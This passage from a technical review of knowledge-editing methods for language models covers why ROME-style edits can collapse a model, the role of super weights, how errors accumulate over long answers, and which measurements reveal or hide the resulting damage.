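The mismatched version makes exactly the right change for the bare prompt, so a test of the edited fact succeeds even though the outputs for other keys are far off.

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the collapsing edits had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. These models represent the first token very differently from later ones, so the two keys barely match. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral normally insert a special token at the start, which keeps the subject out of first position. Removing that token made these models collapse too. The 21 collapsing subjects in Llama 2 instead end in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and the team couldn't explain why.

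Correcting the key mismatch prevents the collapse, which is strong evidence that the mismatch causes it. When the averaged key was used throughout, the highest perplexity after any of the previously collapsing edits was 71 in GPT-2 XL, 52 in GPT-J and 33 in Llama 2, all close to the original values. However, only 5% of those edits succeeded in GPT-2 XL, for the same reason that the bare subject receives only 0.02 of the change in the example. Adding other text before the prompt raised success to 100%, but users don't normally write prompts that way.

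*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) independently reports the same mistake and tests each key used consistently. After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, efficacy was 62.4% with the original code, 97.9% with the averaged key and 99.9% with the bare key. Either key works when used consistently, so the fault lies in mixing them. Specificity was still only 59.5% with the averaged key, compared with 80.6% for the same edits made separately. Correcting the code removes the sudden collapse but not the gradual damage, some of which comes from the feedback loop between large weights and large edits.

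The coding mistake also makes older results on sequential editing harder to interpret. If 85 of 21,919 edits each make GPT-J collapse, a random sequence of 1,000 edits has about a 98% chance of containing at least one of them. A single edit could therefore cause a collapse that looks like accumulated damage. But the mistake can't explain every rapid failure. Yang and colleagues also made 107 ordinary edits in sequence to Llama 2 with fine-tuning and with MEND, a method that trains a second network to predict weight changes. Neither method uses ROME's formula, and both drove perplexity above 2,000.

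### A few weights with outsized influence

Even a small change can be destructive if it affects the wrong weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single weight, which they call a super weight, can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and leave a model unable to generate text. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, using the super weight positions that Yu and colleagues had published.

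| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Size alone doesn't identify super weights. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues set the two largest candidate weights to zero and saw no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights elsewhere, since Yu and colleagues found theirs by looking for extreme activations.

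The number of weights an edit changes is a poor guide to its safety. Training only 100 super weights in OLMo-1B reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy from 60.7% to 25.3%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it from 60.7% to 64.2%, although the researchers ran this comparison only once.

Super weights lie in the second matrix of an MLP, the same kind of matrix that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit modify. An edit could therefore disturb one, but none of these studies traces an editing failure to that cause, and setting a super weight to zero is a much larger change than most edits would make to it. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, may be similarly vulnerable. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small set of these subnetworks that play a pivotal role.

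### Small errors in long answers

OLMo-7B still chose the right answer to most ARC-Easy questions after its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold. Choosing among fixed answers doesn't require the model to write anything, whereas in a long answer every token is another chance to go wrong. Suppose an edited model has a probability q of derailing at each token, meaning that it picks a token from which the answer doesn't recover. The probability of derailing somewhere in n tokens is

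1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Length of answer | q = 0.01% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100 tokens | 1% | 10% |
| 500 tokens | 5% | 39% |
| 2,000 tokens | 18% | 86% |

If q, the chance of derailing at each token, is 0.1%, a test with one-token answers would show a failure in only about one answer in 1,000, while about six out of seven 2,000-token answers would fail. To keep failures below 5% at that length, the model could derail at most about once in 39,000 tokens.

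KL divergence adds up in the same way. If it averages 0.001 per token on the original model's own answers, the total over 2,000 tokens is 2. The original model's typical answer is then about seven times less probable under the edited model.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every token and that the model never recovers. Real models sometimes do recover, and in experiments with VERS, edits early in an answer barely affected later predictions. In other cases, editing a single token can change the whole reply. Finlayson and colleagues steered only the first token of Llama 3 8B Instruct's reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the states of later tokens tended to fall in the refusal basin too, without further steering.

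### Losses that averages hide

If an edit lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on 1% of the questions in a benchmark, the overall score falls by only half a point. In a benchmark of 1,500 questions, that is seven or eight additional errors. If 10% of answers flip for other reasons, the standard error of the change in score is 0.8 points, so the half-point loss can't be distinguished from noise. A separate test of 100 questions on the affected ability would have a standard error of about 5 points, small enough to detect the 50-point loss clearly.

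Averages over many edits hide rare collapses. If each of the 85 edits that made GPT-J collapse scored zero and all the others scored 100%, the average would be 99.6%. A random sample of 100 edits would include none of those 85 about two thirds of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed these collapses because they looked at samples and averages.

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't reveal damage to an ability it doesn't test. Raj's steering settings kept damage within the allowed limit on the benchmarks used to choose them, but lowered accuracy on school mathematics. Unlearning does most of its damage on material close to the forget set, which a general benchmark may not cover.

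### Compensation by later layers

A model can also lose some of its internal components without its answers changing immediately. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by McGrath and colleagues, who disabled individual layers and found that later layers then contributed more, partly restoring the original output.

Later layers can counteract an added vector too. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after an injection, the part of the disturbance along the injected vector shrank exponentially, so later layers must have written in the opposite direction. The disturbance could still have persisted in other directions. The residual stream also gradually became more similar to the undisturbed stream, but this alone is weak evidence of correction, because a fixed disturbance makes up a smaller share of the stream as later layers add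 to it.

Compensation could hide the loss of a backup. Suppose two components each add 3 to the score of the correct answer, and the only other possible answer has a score of 2. The table shows the effect of edits that remove one or both components.

| State of the model | Lead of the correct answer | Its probability | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components work | 4 | 98% | 0 |
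| One removed | 1 | 73% | 0.24 |
| One removed, the other rises to 5 | 3 | 95% | 0.01 |
| Both removed | −2 | 12% | 2.00 |

The model gives the right answer in the first three rows, so accuracy doesn't show that a component is missing. KL divergence shows it unless other parts of the model compensate for the loss. When they do, KL divergence is also small, and the next edit can cause what looks like a sudden failure. Experiments support the existence of compensation, but it is a conjecture that edits use up a model's backups in this way.

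### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues asked whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They trained a single mask that sets some weights of an edited matrix to zero and leaves the rest at their edited values. They trained the mask to make the original fact more likely than the new one, remove at most about 10% of the weights, and keep predictions close to the unedited model's. They used 3,000 separate ROME edits for training and 1,700 others for testing. For MEMIT, they used two batches of 1,000 facts.

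| Model and editor | Edits reversed | Perplexity: original | Edited | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 82% | 17.8 | 44.5 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ROME | 79% | 9.5 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 68% | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 74% | 17.8 | 17.9 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MEMIT | 78% | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 70% | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

In GPT-2 XL, the mask reversed about 70% of the perplexity increase caused by ROME. It also repaired some collapsed models. In the most extreme case, perplexity fell from 21.8 million to 55, which is still three times the original value. A mask trained on some facts also works for others, so much of ROME's damage in this model must depend on a small set of weights that many edits share.

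The result doesn't extend to every model and editor. The mask recovered about half of the small loss in Qwen with ROME. In the other four cases, it raised perplexity further. Setting weights to zero also damages the model, so the mask helps overall only when the first edit did enough harm.

The mask also restored original facts that weren't in its training data. It contains no information about those facts, so they must still be in the edited model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress a fact instead of erasing it. Testing whether the model gives the edited answer can't reveal that the original fact remains, which matters if the aim was to remove dangerous or private information.

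Their explanation of the mechanism is less certain. In GPT-2 XL, the layer ROME edited wrote a signal about 35 times as strong as normal, and later attention layers then contributed far more to the new answer. The mask removed this extra contribution, and applying it during editing reduced ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%. The researchers describe the mechanism as necessary for edits to succeed, but more than a third succeeded without it.

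### Signs that warn of collapse

The size of the weight change gives the earliest warning of damage, because an editor can calculate it before running the edited model. Gupta and colleagues found that the ROME edits that broke the model formed a separate cluster with unusually large updates. But a small update can also do damage, as when removing one super weight harms the model while changing very little of the matrix.

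Perplexity on ordinary text is the most reliable general sign of collapse in these studies. Yang and colleagues created 23 edited versions of each of three models and found that performance on other tasks generally fell as perplexity rose. They could identify the collapsed models by measuring perplexity on just fifty sentences. The usual check on unrelated facts can be badly misleading, as it was for two of their edits to GPT-2 XL.

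| Edit | Unrelated fact unchanged | Perplexity | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the software Motion, Apple → Microsoft | Yes | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Location of Vanderbilt University, Nashville → Toronto | No | 68 | 70.8% |

The first edit destroyed the model but passed the check, while the second failed the check and left the model's general abilities intact.

Normal perplexity doesn't rule out narrower changes. MEMIT changed more than 90% of 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL while perplexity rose only from 17.8 to 17.9. Perplexity tests also give the model the correct text up to each token, so they can't show whether its own errors build up. Testing for that requires having the model generate long answers. Counting repeated words catches models stuck on one phrase, but Yang and colleagues found that a collapsed model can also produce gibberish with little repetition.
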